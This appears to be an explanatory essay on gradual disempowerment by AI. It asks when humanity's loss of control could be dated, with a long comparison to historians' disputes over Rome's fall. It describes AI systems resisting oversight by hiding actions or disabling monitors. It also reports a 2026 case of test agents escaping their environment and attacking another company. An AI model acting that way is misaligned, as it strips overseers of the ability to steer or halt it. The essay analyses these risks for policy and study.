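# When humanity could be said to have lost control in a gradual disempowerment scenario

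## What gradual disempowerment is and why it has no obvious date

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over the work and decisions these depend on. Nobody seizes power, and the AI systems may keep doing what their owners ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea at length. A peer-reviewed version by the same six researchers, *Position* (2025), appeared at a machine-learning conference that July, and CBS News later brought the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

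AI catastrophe scenarios usually involve a faster takeover, in which one system, or several acting together, outmanoeuvres the people in charge. That kind of takeover would have at least a rough date. Gradual disempowerment could lead to much the same outcome without one, which makes it hard to say whether it has happened.

### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues start from the rough claim that economies, governments and cultures mostly produce outcomes people want, and are in this sense "aligned" with human interests. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its summary of the argument, *Gradual disempowerment*, acknowledges wars and pollution but bases the claim on the long run, over which the human population has grown larger, richer and longer-lived.

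Part of this alignment is explicit, as when people vote or choose which products to buy. The rest is implicit and exists because these systems cannot run without people. An employer has to offer terms that workers will accept. A government depends on its citizens for taxes and for clerks, police and soldiers, so it cannot let them become too poor or too angry. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to underrate because no society has ever had to do without it.

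AI could remove the system's dependence on people if machines become the more competitive choice in almost every role, including decision-making, art and even companionship. A firm that kept people in those roles would then lose ground to one that didn't, and governments would face the same pressure. Implicit alignment would disappear first, since the system would no longer need what people supply. Explicit control would weaken along with it. Consumers without wages would have less to spend, and citizens whose labour nobody needed could not threaten to strike. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care whether its citizens felt represented.

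The systems then keep pursuing whatever they already reward, such as profit or attention, while those rewards become less and less tied to human benefit. Where the rewards are already bad for people, AI may make things worse by pursuing them more effectively. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a media company that uses AI to make ever more addictive entertainment and develops techniques that also work for political persuasion.

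The last part of the argument explains why people might not stop the drift even if they noticed it. People who lose ground in the economy would normally turn to the state or to public opinion for protection. But the companies that gain from replacing workers have a motive to influence both, and the more they gain, the more means they have to do so. Domains that might have corrected one another put pressure on one another instead. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

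This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has yet observed the whole sequence. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. The objection is serious, though progress has not stopped so far. If it stopped while much of the economy still needed people, the drift might stop partway too.

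It is also unclear how much implicit alignment matters. Pensioners supply little labour, yet governments in many democracies court them because they vote, which suggests that explicit control can work by itself. But this is weak evidence, because pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to be pensioners one day. There is no clean historical case of a state that needs nobody's labour, which is the situation the argument concerns.

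80,000 Hours lists other grounds for doubt. Advanced AI might help people manage the transition, or the outcome might not be a catastrophe, because people could flourish in a society that benevolent AI systems run for them. The second possibility matters much more for whether to fear the loss of control than for when it occurs, because people can lose control and be content about it.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

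Disempowerment is relative when people's share of influence shrinks, although they may stay rich or grow richer. It is absolute when they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

A fishing village that becomes a resort can illustrate the difference between relative and absolute disempowerment. A woman who has lived there all her life sees her house triple in value. She eats well and the roads are better than they were. But she suffers relative disempowerment, because the shops now stock what visitors buy, the buses run to suit the hotels, and the council cares much more about the season's takings than about her complaints. Her neighbour, who rents, suffers absolute disempowerment when visitors bid up prices until he cannot pay for both heating and food, and no one with the power to help has any reason to.

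If AI systems and the firms that run them took the place of the visitors, disempowerment would be hard to date. Absolute disempowerment would show up in figures that governments already collect, such as those on hunger or homelessness, but relative disempowerment might not. Incomes and life expectancy could both be rising on the day that people's influence became negligible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end human civilisation or human agency, includes this case, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say in where civilisation goes.

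### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of an expert assessment for policymakers, uses "loss of control" to mean that one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is closer to the usual sense of the phrase than gradual disempowerment is. Most of the report's discussion concerns active loss of control, in which AI systems resist oversight, for example by concealing what they do or disabling the tools that monitor them. Passive loss of control can happen without such resistance, when society adopts AI so broadly, and relies on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that people stop exercising control.

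Gradual disempowerment is mainly a passive loss of control. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. People delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check properly. In other cases people could check the decisions but don't, because they trust the system and nothing obliges them to look. Competition makes this worse, since a company or government may delegate more than it would like to keep up with a rival. The 2025 edition acknowledges that passive loss had received "particularly limited study", and the 2026 edition covers it in a footnote and part of a chapter on personal autonomy.

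Some small-scale evidence supports this mechanism. The 2026 edition includes a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI-assisted diagnosis. In a randomised experiment it also includes, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. Both results show how checking can lapse without anyone deciding to give it up, though neither comes close to showing that a society is losing control.

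### Why one kind of loss has a date and the other may not

An active loss of control involves events that can be dated. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that hundreds of agents took part, that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

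So even here, people could argue over whether control was lost at the escape, at the attack, or only when OpenAI could no longer claim to be supervising. Whether the incident counts at all depends on the definition. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines control as lost once people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own, and the incident arguably fits. It does not fit the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because people regained control fairly quickly. Still, the candidate dates all fall within a few weeks, and investigators could settle most of the factual questions using computer logs.

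In gradual disempowerment, it is hard to point to any one step as the loss of control. 80,000 Hours sketches how it might happen. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its competitors, who then copy it. Politicians win elections with AI advisers. Nobody feels disempowered at this stage, because the adopters are succeeding. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy. Officials find that they do not understand the software behind a public service well enough to change it. Most of these steps were sensible at the time, and somebody could probably have reversed any one of them alone.

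*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity has no central authority to watch and no explicit objectives, so it can lose control through many local decisions to delegate, often rational ones, whose effects compound over time. Control here means the ability to set attainable goals, revise them and reliably achieve them, and a population can lose a little of that ability every year.

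Formal control can also outlast effective control. Formal control is the legal or ceremonial right to decide, while effective control is the practical ability to get decisions carried out, even against resistance. If only formal control remained, parliaments would still sit and boards would still vote, so an observer who watched only these proceedings would see no change in any particular year.

A loss of control is hard to date mainly because the question is only partly factual. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a shorthand scale for effective human agency that runs from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong influence. No point on such a scale marks where control ends. Scoring a society also requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, so two careful people could agree on every statistic and still give dates decades apart.

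### Why people want a date anyway

One reason to define how much loss of human influence is too much is to provide warning. Without such a limit, a government that learns influence is declining has no basis for acting. The limit has to come before the point of no return, which is the time after which a stated group, with stated means, can no longer reverse the loss.

The duties placed on AI developers are another reason to define loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53 lists it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier AI should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that companies have to assess and mitigate. Yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on how to prepare for such incidents, found no common definition that would let people act on these duties, either in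 the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The European definition, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), concerns humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In gradual disempowerment, every model in use could have a working off switch while governments and companies depended on the models too heavily to use it. On a plain reading, that situation would not trigger the European duty.

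Forecasts also need dates. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and co-chair of the UN panel, told AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). He may well be right, but readers can't tell from the phrase alone what to look for in 2030 to check, or whether control of AI is the same as control of the society that uses it. Sceptics who say people are still in charge need to explain the same things.

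### Criterion, marker and threshold

Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure human and AI influence but leave the thresholds as an open research question. Setting those thresholds requires three separate choices, which people often conflate when they disagree about dates.

A criterion is the kind of fact that settles whether people have lost control. A marker is an observable quantity or test that stands in for the criterion. A threshold is the value of the marker at which an observer declares control lost or raises an alarm.

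Growing up, for example, is gradual and no event completes it, but the law needs a date. If the criterion is sound judgement, the usual marker is age and the usual threshold is eighteen. Age is a crude marker, since some sixteen-year-olds have better judgement than some thirty-year-olds, but courts use it because they can check it. Someone who thinks adulthood means supporting oneself is using a different criterion, so they would look at earnings and give many people a later date. Arguing over whether the age should be seventeen or eighteen would not settle that disagreement.

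For the loss of human control there are four main candidates:

- By the institutional criterion, people have lost control when they can no longer make the decisions that bind a society, or overrule the AI systems that do.
- By the economic criterion, they have lost it when they earn, spend and allocate too little for the economy to respond to what they want.
- By the military criterion, they have lost it when they can neither direct armed force nor stop it by refusing to take part.
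- By the cultural criterion, they have lost it when AI systems, rather than other people, do most of the shaping of what they believe and want.

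## Whether Rome fell or was transformed

Historians have long argued over a comparable loss, the end of the Roman Empire in the west. In 400 one imperial government ruled western Europe from Britain to Italy, along with much of North Africa. By 500 it was gone, and Goths, Vandals, Franks and other peoples ruled kingdoms on its former land. Textbooks usually put the end in 476, when an army officer named Odoacer removed the last emperor in Italy, a boy known as Romulus Augustulus. The eastern half of the empire, governed from Constantinople, lasted until 1453.

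Some historians say that Rome fell in the fifth century, and others say that it turned into something else. They work from much the same evidence and disagree largely because they have different ideas of what "Rome" was. A historian who thinks of it as a government will look for the time when it stopped governing, while one who thinks of it as a culture may not find a time when it ended.

### What each side thinks ended

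The older view takes its name from Edward Gibbon's *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, which began to appear in 1776. Gibbon called the events of 476 the "Total Extinction of the Western Empire" and saw them as the last stage of a long internal decline. He thought the empire had grown too big to hold together, and that Christianity had weakened it further by drawing young men into religious life instead of the army. The idea of a "fall" was fairly new. Morley and Steinacher's *'Decline and fall'*, a paper on the political uses of Roman history, notes that historians before Gibbon mostly saw a continuous tradition from ancient Rome to Christian Rome.

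The best reason to take internal decline seriously is that the empire had already survived repeated civil wars, with enemies attacking on two frontiers, between 235 and 284, and had emerged intact. Something must have changed if a similar strain could break it in the fifth century. Gibbon put part of the blame on Christianity, but the eastern half was Christian too, and it survived. Bret Devereaux writes in *Rome: Decline and Fall?* (2022) that scholars no longer seriously defend or attack Gibbon.

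Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) did the most to change how historians saw the end of Rome. Brown and the scholars who followed him treated the centuries from about 200 to 800 as a distinct and creative period, "late antiquity", in which new kinds of religious life grew out of Greek and Roman culture. Brown later wrote that one could tell the story of that religious and cultural revolution "without invoking an intervening catastrophe".

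The case for transformation is strong when the subject is culture. The Goths and Franks were a minority in their own kingdoms, and most of the people the emperors had ruled stayed where they had always lived. Devereaux thinks evidence of cultural continuity is "almost trivially easy" to find. The eastern empire also survived, so a historian of religion in Constantinople or Syria can follow the subject through the fifth century without finding a fall.

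But relying on the East is also a weakness. The archaeologist and historian Bryan Ward-Perkins noticed that the first reference guide to late antiquity, published in 1999, almost leaves out the West, and he took this as a tacit admission that something had ended there. *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* (2007), a review article written from the late-antiquity side, acknowledges this gap and urges Brown's followers to address it.

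Walter Goffart agreed that the western government had disappeared but disputed how. He argued that emperors chose to settle armed groups of outsiders on Roman land and support them through the tax system, and that kingdoms grew out of these arrangements without much violence. He called the result "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand". The settlement of Goths in southern Gaul in about 418 fits this account well, because the surviving sources describe it as the government's initiative.

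Goffart's account of Rome's end is the closest to gradual disempowerment, because in it the government gives up control through its own decisions. Devereaux cites a similar point by another historian, Guy Halsall. Halsall thinks the people who took the western empire apart were mostly insiders, who wanted a better position within the system and could not imagine its end.

Peter Heather, a historian of the Roman state and its neighbours, thinks Goffart is wrong about the facts. In *The Fall of Rome*, a 2005 dialogue with Ward-Perkins for their publisher, Heather argues that the Roman government resisted every group that entered after 376, and resisted again whenever the settlers tried to expand, because losing land meant losing taxes and therefore soldiers. In his view, the struggle lasted about seventy years, and the government granted territory only when it could no longer win.

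Heather argues that western Europe lost the central authority that had held much of it together for five centuries. Local landowners made terms with the new kings, and some Roman methods of government continued under those kings, but no central authority united their kingdoms. The loss also affected parts of life that historians tend to study separately, such as education. Wealthy Romans had learned a particular kind of Latin because it led to jobs in the imperial bureaucracy, and they lost their reason to learn it when those jobs disappeared.

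Ward-Perkins agrees with Heather about the violence but focuses more on daily life. The Roman economy had brought comfort to ordinary households as well as rich ones, and writing was so common that the walls of Pompeii were full of painted signs and graffiti. Ward-Perkins argues, mainly from archaeology, that material comfort in the West then fell to "prehistoric" levels. He also thinks "transformation" is a dangerous word. If historians describe every upheaval as a change from one valid system to another, they play down the disasters, and their readers may forget that their own comforts could end too.

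Devereaux sorts the argument into words (culture, language and religion), institutions (mainly states and governments) and things (the economy and the population). Scholars who study religion and culture, especially in the East, tend to find continuity, while those who study western politics, war or economic life tend to find collapse. Training also seems to matter. Devereaux estimates that most medievalists, whose subject begins in the fifth century, accept the continuity view, while most ancient historians, whose subject ends there, now think that there was a real fall and that it was bad.

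Part of this disagreement is factual. Goffart and Heather are both writing about the western state, and they disagree about whether emperors gave land away or had it taken from them. Better evidence could in principle settle that. It could not settle the disagreement between Brown and Ward-Perkins in the same way, because each could accept the other's findings, Brown's on religion and Ward-Perkins's on living standards, and still disagree about whether to call the result a fall.

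### How 476 became the date

The events of 476 were fairly small. The West had been through nine emperors in twenty-one years, with gaps between some reigns, including one of about a year and a half. Generals usually decided who reigned. Brian Croke's *A.D. 476* (1983) describes how one of them, Orestes, drove out the emperor Julius Nepos in 475 and put his own young son Romulus on the throne. In August 476 Orestes's troops, most of them barbarians, demanded land in Italy. Orestes refused, and they rebelled under Odoacer, one of his officers. Orestes died in the rebellion, and Odoacer sent Romulus to live on a family estate in Campania with a comfortable income.

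More unusually, Odoacer did not appoint another emperor. Envoys from the senate in Rome told Zeno, the emperor in Constantinople, that one emperor was enough for both halves of the empire, and the western imperial regalia were sent east. Zeno answered that the West already had an emperor, Nepos, who had fled to Dalmatia, and told Odoacer to take him back. Odoacer never did, though he put Nepos's name on his coins until Nepos was murdered in 480. For four years, Italy had an emperor with a formal title but no effective control.

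Croke found no western writer of the time who commented on what the removal of Romulus meant. The historian Arnaldo Momigliano titled an essay on 476 "caduta senza rumore", a fall without noise. The silence is understandable, since nobody could yet tell this gap between emperors from the earlier ones. Lea Niccolai, in *Why Did Rome Fall?*, imagines a traveller reaching Constantinople in 476 with the news that the Roman Empire had just ended, and thinks that people there would have laughed, since they were living in it.

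The earliest surviving clear statement that the western empire ended in 476 is in a chronicle that Marcellinus Comes, a Latin-speaking official from the Balkans, wrote in Constantinople in about 518 or 519. He wrote that the empire, which Augustus had been the first to rule, had perished with Augustulus. Croke thinks the idea came from records kept in Constantinople, and that a Greek historian, Eustathius of Epiphaneia, had probably written much the same up to fifteen years earlier. Either way, a generation or more had passed since 476.

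Marcellinus gave two dates and apparently felt no need to choose between them. In the same chronicle, under 454, he wrote that the western realm fell with the general Aetius, whom the emperor had just murdered. In Croke's reading, Aetius was the last commander able to hold off the barbarians. This entry uses a military criterion, while the other uses an institutional one.

Later writers preferred 476, perhaps partly for its neatness. The Byzantine chronicler Theophanes noted that western power had begun with one Romulus, the legendary founder of Rome, and ended with another. The date passed through the historian Jordanes to medieval chroniclers and then to the Renaissance. German professors took it up in the eighteenth century, and from them it reached modern textbooks. In 1976 scholars held conferences for its 1,500th anniversary. Croke complains that once a date like this is in the textbooks,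 courses begin and end there whether or not the date deserves it.

It is less clear what purpose the date first served. Marinus Wes proposed in 1967 that it came from Roman senators who resented Gothic rule and regretted the loss of the empire. Croke rebuts this, partly by pointing out that the senate had gained influence under Odoacer and under Theoderic, the Gothic king who replaced him.

In Constantinople, however, the idea could be useful. If Gothic Italy was no longer part of the empire, an emperor who invaded it could say he was taking back Roman land. Marcellinus held a post under Justinian before Justinian became emperor, and Justinian invaded Italy in 535. These facts suggest a motive but don't establish one, because Marcellinus wrote more than fifteen years before the invasion, and Croke treats the entry as a practical judgement about a region that barbarians had overrun. The motive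 is easier to see in the people who kept using the date than in Marcellinus, who first recorded it.

### Whether people noticed at the time

In *East & West in the Fifth Century*, Heather accepts that no Roman author before Marcellinus names the removal of Romulus as the end of the western empire, but he thinks later scholars have made too much of this silence. He puts more weight on what governments did. It was treason for anyone except an emperor to wear the regalia, so by sending it away Odoacer and the senators showed they expected no new emperor in Italy. Zeno, meanwhile, was completing a peace treaty with the Vandals, who held the North African provinces. A western emperor would have needed the taxes from those provinces to pay an army. Constantinople also stopped exchanging new laws with Italy. If Heather is right, Zeno said the West had an emperor but acted as though the western empire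 was finished.

Lost and unwritten histories may also explain the quiet. Many of the Greek histories that covered these years survive only in tenth-century extracts on set topics, such as embassies and plots, so a longer discussion of 476 could easily have been lost. In *The Historiographical Crisis of the Fifth Century* (2025), Niklas Fröhlich finds that Latin chronicles flourished in the West until the 450s, then largely stopped until a revival around 500. He links the break to a political crisis that disrupted the spread of official information, including the names of the consuls, which Romans used to date their years.

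Fröhlich's finding matters beyond Rome because a society that is losing control may also be losing the institutions that would record the loss, such as independent newspapers or statistical offices. A lack of alarm in the record would then be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

People who agree that Rome fell can still disagree about how much the year 476 matters, depending on whether they ask when the emperor lost power or when people stopped trying to restore it. Replying to a reader of the dialogue, Ward-Perkins wrote that he "wouldn't for a moment see 476 as particularly significant", because the emperor had lost almost all effective power long before. Heather replied that the date was important because the last attempts to hold a western imperial structure together failed between 468 and 476.

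The history of 476 is discouraging for anyone hoping to date a loss of control to AI. Odoacer and Zeno adjusted to the change without dating it, and the people who did date it wrote too late to warn anyone. Later generations may also choose a date for their own reasons. A government that wanted emergency powers over AI companies would have a motive to announce that control was already lost, and the companies would have a motive to deny it.

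### Where the comparison breaks down

None of these historians was writing about AI, and the comparison is not theirs. Rome has also been a poor source of lessons. Morley and Steinacher call "decline and fall" a construct that writers of history developed more than a thousand years after the events, and they argue that politicians and commentators mostly use it as rhetoric. The story offers a single explanation for unrelated worries, such as insecure work and alienating technology, so every new grievance looks like further proof of decay. Morley and Steinacher also suspect that Europeans keep returning to Rome out of habit, when other societies might make better comparisons.

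They do allow that careful comparison can be illuminating, and a narrow use of Rome avoids most of the danger. The dispute shows that informed people can date the same gradual loss differently, however little modern societies resemble the Roman Empire. It is not evidence that a loss of control to AI is coming. It is also a single case, which historians have fought over partly because it was already famous, so it may make dating look harder than it usually is.

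The biggest difference from gradual disempowerment is that power in the West passed to other people. Odoacer and Theoderic worked with the senate because its cooperation was useful to them, and they needed farmers and soldiers as much as any emperor had. Ordinary Romans therefore kept some of the influence that comes from being needed, which people might lose to AI systems. In that case, the strongest argument for continuity, that life carried on under new rulers, would be much less comforting.

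How well Rome matches gradual disempowerment also depends on how the empire lost control. If it did so largely by delegating control, as Goffart argues, the match is fairly good. If it did so mainly through war, as Heather argues, the match is much weaker, since gradual disempowerment involves no conquest. Ward-Perkins's test could fail altogether, because material comfort collapsed in the Roman West but need not fall under relative disempowerment.

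Parts of the western empire also recovered. By 511 Theoderic directly ruled far more of it than the emperor Anthemius had in the 460s, and Ward-Perkins thinks that a Gothic king might in time have taken the imperial title. Justinian's armies then retook North Africa. Marcellinus, who had recorded the end of the western empire, extended his chronicle to 534 to include that victory. Justinian's attempt to retake Italy led to about twenty years of war, which Ward-Perkins regards as a disaster for the Italians. Saying that control has been lost is therefore different from saying that it can't be regained, and trying to regain it can do great harm.

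Justinian could try to reconquer the West only because a second Roman state had survived in the East, with its own army and treasury, and with writers who could describe the West as lost. Humanity as a whole has no equivalent outside power. A few countries might fill that role for a while by holding back from AI, but if competition pushed them all to adopt it, no outsiders would be left to say that humanity had lost control or to help regain it.

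## How the date of Rome's fall changes with the criterion

The four criteria for a loss of control also work for Rome, with small changes. A historian can ask when Roman officeholders stopped deciding anything, when Roman armies could no longer defend the West, when the money and goods that supported both ran out, or when people in the West stopped living by Roman language, law and belief. The answers range from the second century to the fifteenth.

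### Institutional dates

Rome's fall is usually dated to 476, when the last emperor in Italy was deposed. One objection is that emperors had stopped governing before then, but that change is harder to date.

One rough test is whether an emperor could get rid of his own leading general and survive. In 408 Honorius ordered the execution of Stilicho, the general who had controlled him since he was a boy. The Gothic leader Alaric then moved against Rome and sacked it in 410, but Honorius kept the throne until he died in 423. In 454 Valentinian III killed his leading general, Aetius, but Aetius's supporters killed Valentinian within months, and after that it was generals who removed emperors.

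Ricimer, a general of Suevic and Gothic descent, dominated the West from 456 until he died in 472. His background seems to have barred him from the throne, so he ruled through other men. In 457 he helped make Majorian emperor. Majorian was capable, and Devereaux thinks he looked for a while as though he might reverse the break-up of the West. But his reforms offended the senators in Rome, who backed Ricimer against him, and in 461 Ricimer had him beheaded. Ricimer then ruled for three months with no emperor before he settled on Libius Severus, an undistinguished senator whom Constantinople never recognised.

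Someone who judges by effective control could therefore date the end to 455 or 461. Both dates are disputable, because in 467 the eastern emperor Leo sent Anthemius to Italy as emperor, with an army. When Anthemius and Ricimer fell out, Ricimer had to besiege Rome for months to remove him. So the office carried real power under Majorian, hardly any under Severus, and some again under Anthemius. Anyone dating the loss has to decide whether to count from the first time effective control lapsed or the last.

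A lawyer might date the fall to 480, when Julius Nepos died. Constantinople still recognized him as the lawful western emperor, and Zeno named no successor. But after 475 Nepos held only Dalmatia, which had been an eastern province since the western government formally ceded it in 437.

Older offices, such as the consulship, lasted longer. By tradition, the Romans created the consulship after expelling their kings, about a thousand years before the last consuls held office. Consuls were the chief magistrates of the Roman Republic, but by the fifth century the post was mostly an honour. Odoacer had western consuls appointed again from 480. The last western consul, Paulinus, was chosen by a Gothic king and took office in 534. The last ordinary consul anywhere was Basilius, an eastern official, in 541, and after him only emperors used the title.

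The end of the senate has no clear date. Justinian's war in Italy scattered its members, some of whom fled Rome when a Gothic army took the city in 546. In about 593 Pope Gregory the Great lamented in a sermon that the senate was gone. Yet a record from 603 describes the senate greeting the images of a new emperor, though it is unclear whether this was a working body or a few men with an old title. The senate house had become a church by 630.

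If the eastern empire counts, the institutional date is 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople. There is good reason to count it, since it was the same state and its people called themselves Romans. But by then its emperor controlled little beyond the city. The people of Gaul and Spain had been living under other governments for almost a thousand years, so a date that late doesn't help explain what happened to them.

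### Military dates

Heather's *Visigoths and the fall of Rome* dates the start of a century of collapse to late summer 376, when two groups of Goths, driven to the Danube by disturbances that the Huns had set off, asked the eastern emperor Valens for asylum. Valens let Goths in because he needed soldiers and farmers. Local officials mistreated them and they revolted. In 378, at Adrianople, they destroyed his army and killed him.

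Devereaux starts the fall of the West with this battle, but he puts more weight on Rome's earlier decision to keep the newcomers apart as allies under their own kings, rather than absorb them into its army and civil life as it often had before. As a result, they were already a united and armed people when they rebelled, and the Romans never managed to move them out.

The year 378 is an awkward date for the end of the western empire because the army lost at Adrianople was the eastern one, and the eastern empire recovered.

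The next candidate is the winter of 406, when Vandals, Alans and others crossed the Rhine into Gaul before moving on to Spain. Heather thinks that by 410 enough outsiders were inside the western empire to start a "vicious circle", in which the army lost soldiers in battle and the loss of land reduced the tax revenue needed to replace them. The government could do little to make up the difference, because about a third of the whole empire's forces had to watch the Persian frontier, and the tax rises that paid for them had already taken most of the spare revenue.

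If Heather is right, the loss became self-reinforcing between 406 and 410. But nobody could have been sure of this at the time, and the West kept winning battles for decades. The crossing may not have been purely a military defeat. In *Gaiseric*, an extract from his history of Justinian's wars, Procopius reports that Honorius agreed to let the Vandals settle in Spain on certain conditions. That sounds more like policy than collapse, but Procopius was writing in about 550, more than a century later, and could easily have made the events seem more orderly than they were.

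A better military marker is whether the soldiers obeyed the government, but it can't be dated to a battle. Western emperors and generals relied more and more on allied barbarian forces, often to fight one another. Alaric joined the Roman army in 392 and spent years alternately working and feuding with Stilicho. When Alaric sacked Rome, he was trying to extract supplies and recognition from Honorius. In 451 Aetius stopped Attila the Hun with a coalition of Visigoths, Franks, Saxons and Burgundians. His victory depended on the consent of kings whom the government could not command.

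To date the fall this way, a historian would need to know what share of the troops answered to the emperor each year, and whether the rest would have followed him in a crisis. Ancestry is a poor guide to this. Stilicho, for example, was of Vandal descent but seems to have thought of himself as a Roman all his life.

The last serious attempt to restore the West by force came in 468. Leo sent more than a thousand ships against the Vandals in Africa, and the western government agreed to pay about a quarter of the cost. The Vandal king, Gaiseric, destroyed at least half the fleet with fireships, and the commander withdrew. Ricimer apparently kept the western ships from sailing.

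The objection to 468 is that it marks a failed rescue. A government that needed another state to plan and largely pay for its recovery had already lost most of its military control. The rescue's failure was also partly due to luck. Ward-Perkins thinks chance events mattered more than deep weaknesses, and that if a few things had gone better in the fifth century, there might, in theory, still be a Roman province of Britannia. On that view, a different wind in 468 could have changed every later date proposed for Rome's fall.

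### Economic dates

Gaiseric had taken Carthage on 19 October 439. The land around it, in what is now Tunisia and eastern Algeria, was the centre of the *annona*, the taxes in kind that supplied Rome with grain and oil. Von Rummel (2011) writes in *Settlement and Taxes* that the conquest brought down the huge apparatus that had sent these goods to Rome.

The loss of Africa soon strained the western budget. NovoScriptorium's *The end of 'Mare Nostrum'* (2021) quotes the government's admission in 444 that "the strength of our treasury is unable to meet the necessary expenses". In a book passage reproduced in *The Buoyant but Plateaued Economy* (2009), Heather finds little sign of trouble with taxpayers before the 440s, when the loss forced Aetius to curb tax privileges. *The end of the world as they knew it*, Kingsley's 2005 review of Ward-Perkins's book, compares the loss to Saddam Hussein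 seizing the oil fields of both Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in 1991.

For the western government, the strongest single date is probably 439, when the Vandals took Carthage, because it helps to explain so many of the others. With less tax revenue, the government could afford fewer soldiers of its own, so it relied more on allies and on the generals who could manage them. The expedition of 468 was an attempt to retake Africa.

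Even so, 439 is less exact than it looks. Kingsley puts the loss of North Africa in 429, when the Vandals crossed from Spain, and NovoScriptorium notes that their raids had left little revenue to collect there even before Carthage fell. More seriously, 439 marks the end of the government's income from Africa, but the African economy carried on. Von Rummel points out that the resources and most of the skilled people stayed where they were, and the Vandals had to work out how to tax them. According to World History Encyclopedia, North Africa remained important in Mediterranean trade.

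#### Living standards

Ward-Perkins uses a different economic marker, the goods that ordinary people owned. According to Kingsley's summary of the evidence, potters at La Graufesenque in southern France fired up to 30,000 pots in a single batch during the century after AD 20. Kingsley writes that after Rome's fall, people in the West lost everything "from ceramic roof tiles to coinage" from their daily lives. Cattle also shrank, from an average height of about 120 centimetres in Roman times to 112 in the early Middle Ages.

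This evidence matters because it covers people who left no writings, and it would be hard to explain away all of it at once. But it dates the decline only very loosely. Ward-Perkins places the decline between the fifth and seventh centuries, while Devereaux reports in the last part of *Rome* that the number of known rural sites in most of the West began to fall earlier, in the late third or fourth century, often by half or more. This is hard to reconcile with Heather's view that farming in the fourth century was, if anything, booming.

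Some of the fall in the number of sites may also be an illusion, because people in the sixth century built more in wood and used less pottery, which makes their villages harder to find than second-century villas. Devereaux thinks the decline is too large and consistent for this to explain it. Other scholars accept that people stopped building in stone but treat this as a choice by local elites, who wanted to display their status in new ways. *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* summarises Ward-Perkins's reply, which is that any such choice was at most an attempt to make the best of bad circumstances.

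One of the most persuasive markers, thigh bone measurements, turned out to be unreliable. Thigh bones are a guide to height and so to nutrition, and the measurements that the economic historian Willem Jongman published in 2007 seemed to show a collapse in the fifth century. In 2019 Jongman and two colleagues used a larger set of bones and found roughly the reverse. People had been shorter when the empire was populous and rich, perhaps because crowding and trade spread disease, and they grew taller as the population fell. Devereaux, who had used the earlier figures, added a correction. He also suspects that burial customs distort the new ones, since wealthy Romans often cremated their dead, which left no bones to measure.

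#### Lead in the ice

The earliest economic date comes from Greenland's ice. Roman smelters extracted silver from ores that also contained lead, releasing some of the lead into the air. Wind carried a little of it to the Arctic, where it settled in snow that became ice. McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice*, took about twelve readings for each Roman year and dated the layers to within a year or two.

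"Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars ..." reports that lead emissions at the height of the empire were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Republic. Emissions plunged with the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, which broke out in AD 165. They reached their lowest level since about 900 BC during the civil wars and epidemics of the third century, when the silver content of the main Roman silver coin also fell below 4%. The first major recovery came in about AD 750. By this measure, the western economy began to decline about three centuries before Odoacer deposed the western emperor in 476.

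The timing of the downturn looks well supported. In *Pan-European atmospheric lead pollution, enhanced blood lead levels, and cognitive decline*, McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2025) averaged three Arctic ice cores and found that high lead levels ended at the time of the same plague. Peat bogs provide a partly independent check. In *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, Delile, Dendievel and colleagues (2026) compared lead in European peat with the chemistry of known ores. Their index of mining pollution fell by about half between the early and late Roman periods. Those periods are too long to confirm the year of the downturn, and Delile and colleagues think Roman mining contracted gradually and unevenly.

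It is much less certain what the lead indicates. It tracks silver production, and from the late third century the Romans relied mainly on gold and copper-alloy coins, so low lead levels after that don't necessarily mean the economy was poor. McConnell and colleagues also calculate that smelting just east of the Rhine affected the Greenland record up to five times as strongly as smelting in parts of southern Spain, so a shift in mining locations could look like a change in the amount of mining.

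Even if the lead record tracked the whole economy, it would be a bad marker of control. Emperors governed the West for more than two centuries after the Antonine plague, some of them very effectively. At most, the downturn shows when the empire began to lose its spare capacity to cope with later shocks.

### Cultural dates

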